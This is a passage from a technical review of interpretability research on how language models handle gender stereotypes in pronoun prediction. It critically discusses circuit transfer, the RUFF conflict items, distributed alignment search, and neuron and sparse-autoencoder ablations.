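Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used a test of this kind. They created 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect object prompts or changing the syntax. To find out whether the circuit from variant $i$ worked on variant $j$, they calculated

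$$\text{shortfall} = F(C_j, j) - F(C_i, j)$$

where $F(C_i, j)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit from variant $i$ on test prompts from variant $j$. They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the noise, which they estimated by bootstrapping the test prompts.

Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither. Edge overlap only weakly predicted transfer, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one direction and 0.45 for neither.

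Rai and colleagues also showed why pooling different kinds of prompt is risky. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, so the two tasks needed different circuits. Yet a single circuit found on an equal mixture of both scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A circuit found on a mixture of pro- and counter-stereotypical prompts could also score well on both while combining two separate mechanisms.

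Their noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts, but not a new search or a new wording. A study of stereotypes should include both:

1. Find circuits on several samples and several wordings of the counter-stereotypical prompts, keeping the jobs the same.
2. Test them all on a separate set of counter-stereotypical prompts. The spread of their scores is the noise level.
3. Find a circuit on the matching pro-stereotypical prompts and test it on the same set.
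4. Count the shortfall as an effect of the stereotype only if it is clearly larger than the noise.

For example, suppose the circuits from step 2 have logit differences between 1.4 and 1.9 in favor of the correct pronoun. If the pro-stereotypical circuit scores 1.3, that is little evidence of a stereotype. If it scores −1, it gives the wrong pronoun the higher logit, and a change in wording is unlikely to be the reason.

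The example uses logit differences because faithfulness scores become unreliable when the model barely favors either answer, which can happen on counter-stereotypical prompts. Wu and colleagues found that extreme faithfulness scores mostly come from prompts where the model's response is weak. On one subject-verb prompt, a 31-edge circuit scored within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but the distance rose to about 80 as the circuit grew.

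## Tests in which the stereotype and the context disagree

If a model completes "The nurse finished his shift and said that" with "he", the stereotype alone can't explain its answer. Prompts like this, where the stereotype and the context disagree, are the main way to find out which of the two a model follows. But a model can produce "he" for other reasons, so researchers also use several kinds of control.

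### Four kinds of control

| Control | Example | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped pronoun | "The nurse finished his shift and said that" | The model only follows the stereotype |
| Neutral word | "The musician finished his shift and said that" | The model needs a stereotype to get the answer right |
| Balanced set | Nurses and mechanics, each with "his" and "her" equally often | The model prefers one pronoun whatever the prompt |
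| Conflict item | A prompt for which each candidate mechanism predicts a different answer | Any mechanism whose prediction fails decides the answer |

A model can pass both the flipped-pronoun test and the neutral-word test just by repeating "his".

These tests need prompts about both male nurses and female mechanics, because a model that always answers "he" gets every prompt about a male nurse right and fails only on those about female mechanics. Haklay and colleagues found and tested their WinoBias circuits only on items with "she", so their experiment lacked this control.

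A conflict item separates more explanations at once than an item in which the stereotype and the context agree. Suppose the model could be following the context, following the stereotype or repeating the latest pronoun. With only "he" and "she", at least two of these explanations would predict the same pronoun, so the prompt needs a third pronoun, and "they" is the obvious choice.

### A prompt with three possible answers

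Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, built a dataset called RUFF that makes such conflicts possible. It has more than 5 million short texts about people in 60 occupations. Each text introduces a person with a pronoun, may then talk about somebody else, and finally asks for the first person's pronoun again. One item looks like this:

| Part | Text | Pronoun it suggests |
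|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day." | "they", from the context |
| Distractor | "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply." | "she", the latest pronoun |
| Task sentence | "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." | "he", from the stereotype |

The right answer is "they". Two people who filled in 600 such items were each right 99.8% of the time. Language models did much worse. A single distractor sentence lowered their accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points.

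To find out why, Gautam and colleagues looked at errors where the distractor's pronoun differed from the one the model prefers without any context. In 74% to 93% of these errors, the model chose one of those two pronouns. In decoder-only models, which read from left to right as GPT-2 does, most errors repeated the distractor's pronoun, and that share rose to almost 85% as the number of distractors increased. At least in these texts, repetition therefore seems to cause more errors than the stereotype does.

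Gautam and colleagues point out that the correct pronoun always comes first in RUFF, so a model could get every item right by returning the first pronoun in the text. A correct answer shows that the model didn't follow the stereotype or repeat the latest pronoun, but not that it linked "they" to the technician.

### Swapping directions instead of components

Answers show which mechanism wins, but a mechanism that loses may still be active inside the model. Trinley and colleagues therefore looked for three mechanisms in the activations of models working on RUFF items:

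- **Binding:** the model links the technician to "they" in the introduction and retrieves the pair later.
- **Recency:** the model repeats the latest pronoun.
- **Stereotype:** the model uses the pronoun it associates with the occupation.

Their main tool was distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis, which means that researchers swap directions in the model's activations instead of whole components.

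An invented example shows why these tests help. Suppose a model stores a pronoun (1 for "she", −1 for "he") and a job (1 for technician, −1 for nurse) in two neurons. The first neuron holds the pronoun plus the job, and the second holds the pronoun minus the job. A male technician gives the values 0 and −2, and a female nurse gives 0 and 2. Swapping the first neuron's value between the two prompts changes nothing, while swapping the second's changes both the pronoun and the job.

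The researcher could also measure the same activations along two new axes, the sum of the neurons and their difference. The sum depends only on the pronoun, and the difference depends only on the job. Replacing only the sum changes the male technician's values to 2 and 0, which stand for a female technician.

In a real model, nobody knows the right axes in advance, so the method learns them:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and record its residual stream at one layer.
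2. Run it on a base prompt up to the same layer, and rotate both sets of activations onto new axes.
3. Replace the base's values on some of these axes with the source's values.
4. Rotate the result back and let the model finish.
5. Compare the answer with the one that the hypothesis predicts, and adjust the rotation so that the two agree more often.

After training, researchers use new pairs of prompts to measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Trinley and colleagues used a version of the method from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) that also learns how many axes to swap.

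The method only allows rotations, which guards against the meaningless matches that Sutter and colleagues obtained with more flexible maps.

Even a perfect match can mislead researchers about what the directions contain. Geiger and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They found directions that behaved exactly like a record of this relation. They later found that the directions held the identities of the two words, from which the model could work out the relation later. Similarly, directions that seem to hold a bound pair of "technician" and "they" might hold two separate pieces of information.

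### Three diagnostic sets

Trinley and colleagues presented each RUFF item as a multiple-choice question and compared the model's scores for "he", "she" and "they". They built three sets of 14,400 items. In each set, two of the mechanisms agree about the source prompt, which is meant to isolate the third. The paper's examples have the following pronouns, in the order context, latest, stereotype:

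| Agreement in the source | Base | Source | Mechanism the set isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding and recency | they, she, he | she, she, he | Stereotype |
| Binding and stereotype | they, she, he | he, she, he | Recency |
| Recency and stereotype | they, he, he | she, he, he | Binding |

For example, in the first set, swapping either the binding directions or the recency directions should make the model answer "she", whereas swapping the stereotype directions should make it answer "he".

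Different mechanisms might operate at different depths, so Trinley and colleagues first trained on a mixture of the sets at every second layer and picked the best layer for each mechanism. They then trained fully on each set. They did this for six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In the table, the first number is the best accuracy in the layer search and the second is the accuracy on the set that isolates the mechanism:

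| Model | Binding | Stereotype | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.38 | 0.78 / 0.89 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.94 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.84 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.72 / 0.78 |
| Gemma-9B | 1.00 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.70 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.87 |

Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three mechanisms are recoverable in every model and that none of them dominates. They also suggest that the mechanisms are at different depths. The evidence for this is weaker, since all three peak at layer 8 in Llama-8B, and the paper is inconsistent about the best layers for OLMo-7B.

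They then froze each trained rotation and tested it on all three sets. The recency rotation behaved differently from the others. In Qwen-7B, it scored 0.90 on the set that isolates recency, while the binding and stereotype rotations scored 0.32 and 0.39. On the set that isolates the stereotype, it scored only 0.53, while the binding rotation scored 0.94 and the stereotype rotation 0.81. The binding and stereotype scores also tended to rise and fall together in most other models, although in Gemma-9B they differed by 0.26 on the set that isolates the stereotype.

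If this overlap is real, a model's pronoun circuit may use much the same directions for "this technician goes by 'they'" and "technicians are men". Patching those directions would then affect both the model's use of the stated pronoun and its association of technicians with men.

### How much the swaps show

Trinley and colleagues report no random-rotation baseline, so scores such as 0.58 and 0.60 are weak evidence. When Wu and colleagues tested four hypotheses about how a model decides whether a price lies between two bounds, random rotations scored about 0.50 for two of the hypotheses and 0.60 for the other two. Wu and colleagues rejected hypotheses whose scores peaked at around 0.72, because the model itself was right 85% of the time and better hypotheses reached that level. Chance may be lower on Trinley and colleagues' task, which has three answers instead of two.

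Another problem is that, in the examples of the diagnostic sets, only the context's pronoun changes between base and source. The job and the pronoun that the paper lists as the latest stay the same. (The source texts mention only the technician, so in the second and third sets the "latest" pronoun doesn't occur in the source.) If the other items follow this pattern, a swap that changed nothing would count as a success for recency whenever the model was already repeating the latest pronoun, and as a success for the stereotype whenever it was already giving the stereotypical one. The scores for these two mechanisms would then partly measure what the model answers without the swap, rather than what the swapped directions carry.

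Trinley and colleagues gave each model the task sentences without any context and took the pronoun it preferred for each occupation as the stereotype. An advantage of this method is that the labels reflect the model's own associations instead of crowd ratings. But OLMo-1B preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurses, and OLMo-7B preferred "she" for nearly all of them, including firefighters and engineers. For these models, the label reflects a general preference for one pronoun and has little to do with the occupation.

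This affects the result for Qwen-7B, which had the highest stereotype score of the six models (0.95) on the set that isolates the stereotype. It preferred "he" for almost every occupation, so a swap that always produced "he" would score close to 1. Even in items with no distractor, Qwen-7B was right 90% of the time when the answer was "he", 53% when it was "she" and 13% when it was "they". A strong preference for "he" would explain these numbers without any stereotype about technicians.

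Kumar and colleagues found something similar in their multiple-choice test. On sentences without added context, the order of "he" and "she" in the prompt generally predicted the answer better than the stereotype did. Trinley and colleagues randomized the order of the options, which should keep this effect from favoring one pronoun overall.

### A mixture of three mechanisms

Trinley and colleagues next asked how the mechanisms combine. They modeled the score of each pronoun $a$ as a weighted sum:

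$$\text{score}(a) = w_B\,[a = b] + w_R(r)\,[a = r] + w_S(s)\,[a = s]$$

Here $b$, $r$ and $s$ are the pronouns that binding, recency and the stereotype predict. Each term in square brackets equals 1 if the equation is true and 0 otherwise. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Binding has one weight for all pronouns, but recency and the stereotype have a separate weight for each pronoun.

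They fitted the weights to the pronoun probabilities of ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. They obtained these probabilities by patching the whole residual stream from source to base at one layer, with no learned rotation. The mixture is therefore a separate test, and its success does not show whether distributed alignment search found the right directions.

Their measure of success was the Jensen–Shannon similarity. It compares two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M$:

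$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}{2}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The similarity is 1 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 0 for distributions that have no outcome in common. The full mixture scored between 0.915 and 0.995. The table gives the results for the six smaller models:

| Model | Full mixture | Without binding | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
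|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

Trinley and colleagues summarize the first column by saying that the mixture accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behavior. These percentages are similarity scores, which are much more forgiving than the share of answers predicted correctly. Suppose a model gives "he" 50%, "she" 30% and "they" 20%, and the mixture predicts 30%, 50% and 20%. The mixture picks the wrong pronoun, but the similarity is still 0.96. Binding alone scores between 0.70 and 0.98 across the ten models, so the full mixture often has little room to improve on a single mechanism.

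OLMo-1B is the clearest case. The stereotype term alone scores 0.991, but this model's stereotype label is "he" for every occupation, so the term predicts the same probabilities for every prompt. It therefore can't explain how the model chooses pronouns, however high its score.

The other main conclusion is that recency and the stereotype account for most of the signal, while binding contributes little. Dropping binding lowers the similarity by at most 0.024 in any of the ten models, and in OLMo-13B the similarity rises by 0.022. Binding's small contribution may be partly due to the formula, which gives binding one weight and the other terms three each. Recency can also substitute for binding in texts with no distractor, where the latest pronoun is the correct one. The rise in OLMo-13B is odd, because setting the binding weight to zero turns the full mixture into the smaller one, so a well-fitted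 full mixture should never do worse on the same data.

The models' accuracy also suggests that context plays more than a minor role in at least some of them. With one distractor, Gemma-9B was right 80% of the time, and 81% of the time when the answer was "they". Repeating the latest pronoun is always wrong on these items, and none of Gemma-9B's stereotype labels is "they", so the model must be getting "they" from the introduction, whether by binding it to the person or by returning the first pronoun.

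### Removing attention heads

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that carry the pronoun to the answer. They made pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the introduction or the distractor comes first. They then patched the output of each head from the introduction-first prompt into the other one, and ranked the heads by how much they raised the score of the technician's pronoun. Finally, they set the top-ranked heads to zero on 50 new items:

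| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| OLMo-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |

Removing 11 chosen heads lowers OLMo-1B's accuracy far below the one in three expected from guessing, so it now tends to choose a wrong pronoun. Removing random heads has little effect, which is good evidence that the chosen heads matter on these prompts. Removing the chosen heads from Llama-8B barely changes its accuracy, and removing random heads does just as much damage. Llama-8B may use many heads for this task, or other heads may compensate for the missing ones.

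Trinley and colleagues think that these heads copy the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, and that binding and the stereotype both use them. This would explain why the binding and stereotype rotations overlap. But the experiment measured only accuracy on items where the context gives the answer. It didn't test whether a model without these heads still prefers "he" for a technician when there is no context. The technician's pronoun in the paper's example is also "he", so the context and the stereotype agree. Heads that raise the score of "he" on such an item could be carrying information from the context or the stereotype.

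A second search looked for heads that copy the latest pronoun. It found no small group with large effects, which suggests that many heads contribute to the copying. Removing the heads it did find sometimes raised accuracy, from 0.46 to 0.90 in Qwen-7B (one head removed) and from 0.48 to 0.76 in Llama-8B (21 heads removed). Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that recency competes with the route that uses better information. But in their example for this test, the latest pronoun is also the correct one, so removing heads that copy it should lower accuracy.

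The study used only items with at most one distractor, so its results may not hold for longer texts. It also left out reasoning models, which make different mistakes on this task. Its most useful finding for circuit research is probably the overlap between binding and the stereotype, which a better-controlled experiment could confirm or refute.

### A stereotype that belongs to nobody

All these tests attach the stereotype to the person whose pronoun the model has to predict. In October 2026, Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether that link is necessary. They collected 124 concepts with a gender association, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store, and placed each of them in two kinds of sentence:

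- **Direct:** "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store."
- **Indirect:** "Someone walked past a cosmetics store."

The model then had to give the person's likely gender. Matched controls replaced the concept with something general, such as "Someone was walking down the street." With 21 neutral concepts and four wordings of each kind of sentence, there were 1,160 prompts. Chen and colleagues gave them to nine models.

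Across all the concepts, indirect sentences, such as those about walking past a store, kept 73% of the shift produced by direct ones, such as those about shopping there. In the indirect sentences, female-associated concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%.

Chen and colleagues also tested four base models, which have had no instruction tuning, by measuring the probabilities of words such as "she" and "he" right after the sentence. The log odds shifted towards the stereotyped gender by 0.81 in the direct sentences. In the indirect ones they shifted by 0.66, enough to nearly double the odds. The indirect shift was 63% as large as the direct one in Qwen 2.5 7B and 92% as large in Mistral 7B.

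The neutral concepts show that some of the shift comes from the wording. In Llama 3.2 3B, direct sentences with neutral concepts moved the log-odds 0.48 towards female words, while those with male-associated concepts moved them only 0.24 towards male words. Chen and colleagues point out that this offset cancels when they average over male and female concepts. The separate results for each gender are less reliable.

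The study measures word probabilities but includes no patching or circuit analysis, so it can't show whether the direct and indirect effects use the same components. But it suggests a mechanism that the RUFF experiments leave out, in which a gendered word anywhere in the text influences the next pronoun. In the technician item, "repair" might make "he" more likely by as much as "technician" does. Replacing "technician" with a neutral word would then remove only part of the association.

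The indirect sentences could also serve as a control for circuits. A researcher could take a circuit found on "The nurse said that" and run it on "The musician walked past a nail salon and said that". If the circuit still makes "she" more likely, it responds to female-associated words in general and doesn't identify the person the pronoun refers to.

### When the text is harder to read

A stereotype might also matter more when the context is hard to use. Marcuzzi and colleagues, whose study of learner errors also dates from October 2026, compared the two halves of WinoBias separately. When mistakes affected about 30% of the words, accuracy fell as follows:

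| Model | Pro-stereotypical, clean | With errors | Counter-stereotypical, clean | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 84.9% | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 94.7% | 90.1% | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% | 85.0% | 70.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.3% | 91.8% | 83.9% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.7% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 78.7% |

The average loss was 4.8 percentage points on pro-stereotypical items and 9.8 on counter-stereotypical ones. Both versions of a sentence contained the same mistakes, so the mistakes can't explain the difference. Random guessing can't explain it either. If the mistakes turned some answers into random guesses, the loss would be larger on pro-stereotypical items, because accuracy on them starts further above 50%.

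Wrong prepositions lowered accuracy most on counter-stereotypical items, by 12.4 points, compared with 4.1 on pro-stereotypical ones. Prepositions help to show who did what to whom, and a model needs that information to override a stereotype. On tests where no stereotype suggests an answer, such as the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, accuracy fell by at most 4.6 points.

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that models fall back on the stereotype when errors hide the structure of a sentence. One of their examples is "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him." Mistral correctly identified "him" as the housekeeper in all ten attempts on the error-free version. When the sentence contained errors, it chose the carpenter in eight out of ten attempts, and in one of these answers it explained that "housekeeper" typically refers to a woman.

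As further evidence, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on other sentences that contained learner errors. Learner errors in the WinoBias sentences then widened the model's accuracy gap by 3.0 points, compared with 6.5 points for a copy fine-tuned on clean sentences.

These results fit a model that uses the stereotype as a fallback, but they would also fit one in which the stereotype is always active. In the earlier invented example, where the context adds 3 and the stereotype adds or subtracts 2, the model scores 5 on pro-stereotypical items and 1 on counter-stereotypical ones. If errors weaken the context from 3 to 1, the scores become 3 and −1. The model now gets the counter-stereotypical item wrong, although the stereotype is as strong as before. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to measure the components that carry the stereotype with and without errors. The contribution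 of these components should grow if the stereotype is a fallback and stay the same if it is always active.

### Rare pairings

A model may score lower on counter-stereotypical items because they are rare, rather than because a stereotype is pulling it towards the wrong answer. The pairing of "nurse" with "his" is uncommon in ordinary text, and models tend to be worse at what they have seen less often. RUFF shows how strong this kind of effect could be. With no distractor, OLMo-1B was right 78% of the time when the answer was "he" but only 15% when it was "they".

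A balanced set removes part of the problem. If nurses and mechanics each appear with both "his" and "her", any general difficulty with a pronoun or a job affects stereotypical and counter-stereotypical items equally. But balancing can't correct for the fact that counter-stereotypical pairings are usually rarer.

The pattern of errors can help distinguish a stereotyped association from general trouble with unfamiliar pairings. If an association pulls a model away from "his" after "nurse", its mistakes should mostly be "her". If the trouble is general, more of its mistakes should be other pronouns, such as "they" or the pronoun used for someone else in the text. This test requires at least three possible answers, which is another reason to prefer items like those in RUFF.

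Researchers could also add uncommon jobs with no strong gender association, such as "lexicographer", which is rarely followed by either "his" or "her". If a model handles these items as badly as it handles male nurses, rarity alone may explain the result. Even this comparison can't completely separate rarity from stereotype, since a language model learns its stereotypes from how often words occur together.

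## Whether stereotypes and factual gender share components

A language model that links "nurse" to "she" also links "woman" to "she". If it uses the same components for both, which is called entanglement, switching off the stereotype will also damage its factual gender associations for words such as "woman" and "sister". If the components are separate, it should be possible to remove the stereotype carefully without this damage.

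Veloso and Schütze recently found that stereotypes and factual gender are "severely entangled" in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) concluded instead that the two are largely independent in Gemma-2-9B, and that ablation can reduce bias without harming the model's ability to recognize gender and race.

### Twenty kinds of gender prompt

GKnow, the benchmark that Veloso and Schütze built, varies both what a prompt reveals about a person and what the model has to predict. Each can be a pronoun, an explicit gender word ("woman"), a first name, a noun with factual gender ("sister") or a word with stereotypical gender ("nurse" or "nurturing"). They leave out the five combinations in which both are of the same kind, so 20 types of prompt remain. These are some of them:

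| The prompt gives | The model predicts | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender word | Pronoun | "The woman is nice, isn't" (she) | Factual |
| First name | Gender word | "Mary identifies as" (female) | Factual |
| Stereotyped word | Pronoun | "The nurse is nice, isn't" (she) | Stereotypical |
| Pronoun | Stereotyped word | "She is a" (nurse) | Stereotypical |

The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts, of which Veloso and Schütze used 6,992. They concentrated on predicting pronouns and gender words, because on the other types the models gave the expected answer an average probability of about 0.2% at most. This left eight types of prompt. For each one they ran EAP-IG, increased the size of the circuit in steps of 10,000 edges until it reached a faithfulness of 80%, and then tested it on the other seven types. The table shows the resulting cross-task faithfulness in Llama:

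| Source of factual gender | Answer | Stereotype circuit on factual prompts | Factual circuit on stereotype prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender word | Pronoun | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| First name | Pronoun | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Noun | Pronoun | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Pronoun | Gender word | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| First name | Gender word | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Noun | Gender word | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The stereotype circuits do very well on factual prompts. One of them fully recovers the model's behavior on prompts that give a pronoun and ask for a gender word, while the circuit found on those prompts reaches only 0.91. The factual circuits do much worse on stereotype prompts.

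The contrast prompts may explain this asymmetry. To find the stereotype circuits, Veloso and Schütze replaced stereotyped words with explicitly male or female ones, as in Hanna and colleagues' gender-bias task. These circuits would therefore include components for factual gender regardless of where the model stored its stereotypes. The factual circuits don't have this problem, so their scores on stereotype prompts, 0.42 to 0.75, are the better evidence. These scores suggest that stereotypes and factual gender share some components.

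Circuit size could also have contributed to the score of 1.00. The circuit with that score has an edge overlap of only 0.08 with the circuit found on those prompts. If the two circuits were the same size, they would have about 15% of their edges in common. But a circuit of 10,000 edges that lies entirely inside one of 125,000 would also give an overlap of 0.08, and a very large circuit can do well on tasks it wasn't found on. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that their large circuit for naming categories ("diamonds, and other") also had moderate faithfulness on gender bias.

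### What an unrelated circuit would score

These scores are hard to judge without knowing how well a circuit for an unrelated task would do. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, provide a baseline for the same Llama model. They found circuits for ten tasks, keeping the top 2.5% of edges in each, and tested each circuit on every task. Their gender task uses factual gender and contrasts prompts such as "The mother cried because" with "The father cried because".

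| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on the gender task |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, spelling out formulas, and parsing (seven tasks) | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Naming a category, as in "roses, and other" | 0.20 |
| Subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet" | 0.49 |
| The gender task itself | 0.99 |

A truly unrelated circuit therefore scores about zero, so circuit size alone can't explain the high scores in GKnow. But a circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" recovers half of the model's preference for the right pronoun, although that choice doesn't depend on gender. Both tasks require a word to agree with an earlier one, so they may share some general components. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found a similar pattern in five models, where circuits for grammatical tasks worked better on other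 grammatical tasks than on tasks such as reasoning.

Against this baseline, a score of 0.75 for a factual circuit on stereotype prompts is good evidence of shared components, while 0.55 is not much higher than the score for subject-verb agreement. The comparison is rough because the prompts and circuit sizes differ. It also covers only pronouns, and there is no such baseline for Olmo, where the GKnow scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.13.

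The scores also don't show which part of the computation is shared. "The nurse said that" and "The woman said that" both lead to a choice between "he" and "she", so the last steps could be the same even if the model looks up the gender of "nurse" and "woman" in different places. Veloso and Schütze describe a neuron in Olmo's last layer that fits this account. Its output points towards words such as "spokesman" and "Brothers" in one direction and "she", "her" and "woman" in the other. It is among the important neurons for predicting pronouns after gender words, nouns, names and stereotyped words. Removing a neuron so close to the output would affect all of these predictions, even if the model processes these kinds of words separately in earlier layers.

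### Removing neurons

Veloso and Schütze then tested whether they could remove the stereotype alone. They ranked neurons by their effect on prompts that ask for the gender of a stereotyped person, such as "the nurturing person". To estimate the effect, they averaged slopes much as EAP-IG does, here while raising each neuron's value from zero to its normal level. They set the top 10 or 50 neurons to zero and recorded how the model divided its probability between the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). With 50 neurons removed, the percentages changed as follows:

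| Model | Prompts | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Stereotypical | 67.7 → 47.0 | 28.9 → 23.8 | 3.4 → 29.2 |
| Llama | Factual | 91.5 → 79.9 | 7.2 → 12.4 | 1.3 → 7.8 |
| Olmo | Stereotypical | 63.7 → 56.3 | 26.6 → 31.1 | 9.7 → 12.6 |
| Olmo | Factual | 90.1 → 82.8 | 8.0 → 13.5 | 2.0 → 3.7 |

In Olmo, the expected answer lost about seven points of probability on both kinds of prompt, as expected if the two are entangled. In Llama, the ablation did more damage to factual gender than to the stereotype if we compare only the two genders. The stereotyped answer was 2.3 times as likely as its opposite before the ablation and 2.0 times afterwards, while the ratio for factual gender fell from 12.8 to 6.5. The stereotyped answer did lose almost twice as much probability as the factual one, which makes the ablation look somewhat selective, but all of that probability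 went to the neutral word.

DiFair, a benchmark by Zakizadeh and colleagues (2023), gives clearer evidence. It consists of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, some with a cue to the person's gender and some without. An unbiased model that understands gender should strongly favor one gender when there is a cue and neither when there isn't. Removing the 50 neurons from Llama reduced the gap between male and female words by about two thirds in both cases, from 45.6 to 15.3 points with a cue and from 6.5 to 2.2 without. In Olmo, both gaps fell by about half. The test was small, with 49 sentences that had a cue and 63 that didn't.

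The damage was not visible on StereoSet, where the probability of the stereotypical completion in Llama fell from 65.3% to 62.6%. That looks like a small improvement, though it may not be a real change.

As a control, Veloso and Schütze also removed random neurons from Llama. This had almost no effect, so the damage depends on which neurons they remove. Removing neurons that mattered only for stereotyped prompts also had almost no effect, and made the stereotyped answer slightly more likely. This fits entanglement, although neurons that appear in only one ranking may just be the weaker ones.

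The damage depends heavily on the ablation method. When Veloso and Schütze replaced the 50 neurons' values with averages instead of zero, Llama's losses shrank to 6.1 points on stereotyped prompts and 3.3 on factual ones, while Olmo's grew to 13.9 and 32.5. Some of the neurons also do more than encode gender. On stereotyped pronoun prompts, removing five of Olmo's top neurons cut the total number of personal pronouns among each prompt's ten most likely next words from 308 to 130, while the number of verbs rose.

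### Removing features instead of neurons

A single neuron can take part in several unrelated computations. Two functions might therefore share neurons and still be separable in some other way. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find smaller, cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

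Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few of the many features are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable property of the text. For example, one feature might respond to hospitals and another to women. Setting the strength of the women feature to zero would remove it from "nurse" and leave the hospital feature intact. This works only if the autoencoder's features match how the model divides up the information.

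Shan and Mueller used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight words and asked it to label each one. In the stereotype tasks, the words were 41 occupations, and the labels were two genders or four races. In another task, the labels were levels of education. The control tasks used 400 first names, and the right answer was the gender or race usually associated with each name. If ablation removed stereotypes about occupations and left name recognition intact, the two would be separable.

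They chose features by two methods. Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the probability of the model's answer. Correlation measures how closely a feature's activity follows a demographic label. For each method, they set the top 100 features in every layer to zero.

They measured bias for each occupation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and a reference, and then averaged the results:

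$$\text{bias} = \sum_c P(c)\,\log_2\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of answers with label $c$, and $R(c)$ is the share in the reference. For gender and race, the reference is an equal share for every label. An occupation that the model labels female half the time scores 0 for gender bias, and one that it always labels female scores 1. The maximum for race is 2. For education, the reference is US data on the education of people in each occupation. Attribution gave these results:

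| Features taken from | Bias | Change in bias | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of names | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6.1% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Race of names | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34.2% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Education of occupations | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75.5% | Not applicable |

In relative terms, accuracy rose by 0.8% for gender and fell by 2.1% for race. Education bias rose because the model started to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. For teachers, it had originally answered with a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's the rest, but after the ablation it always answered "Bachelor". When features were chosen by correlation instead, removing them reduced education bias by 30.7%.

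Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and demographic recognition have independent mechanisms, although each kind of bias needs its own removal method. The race result supports this fairly well, at least in this test, but the gender result is much weaker.

### How small the gender effect was

Gender bias hardly changed for most occupations. Shan and Mueller name three exceptions: cook, whose score fell by 0.59, and CEO and supervisor, whose scores each fell by 0.54. The average score fell by 0.042 across 41 occupations, a total of about 1.7, and these three account for 1.67 of that.

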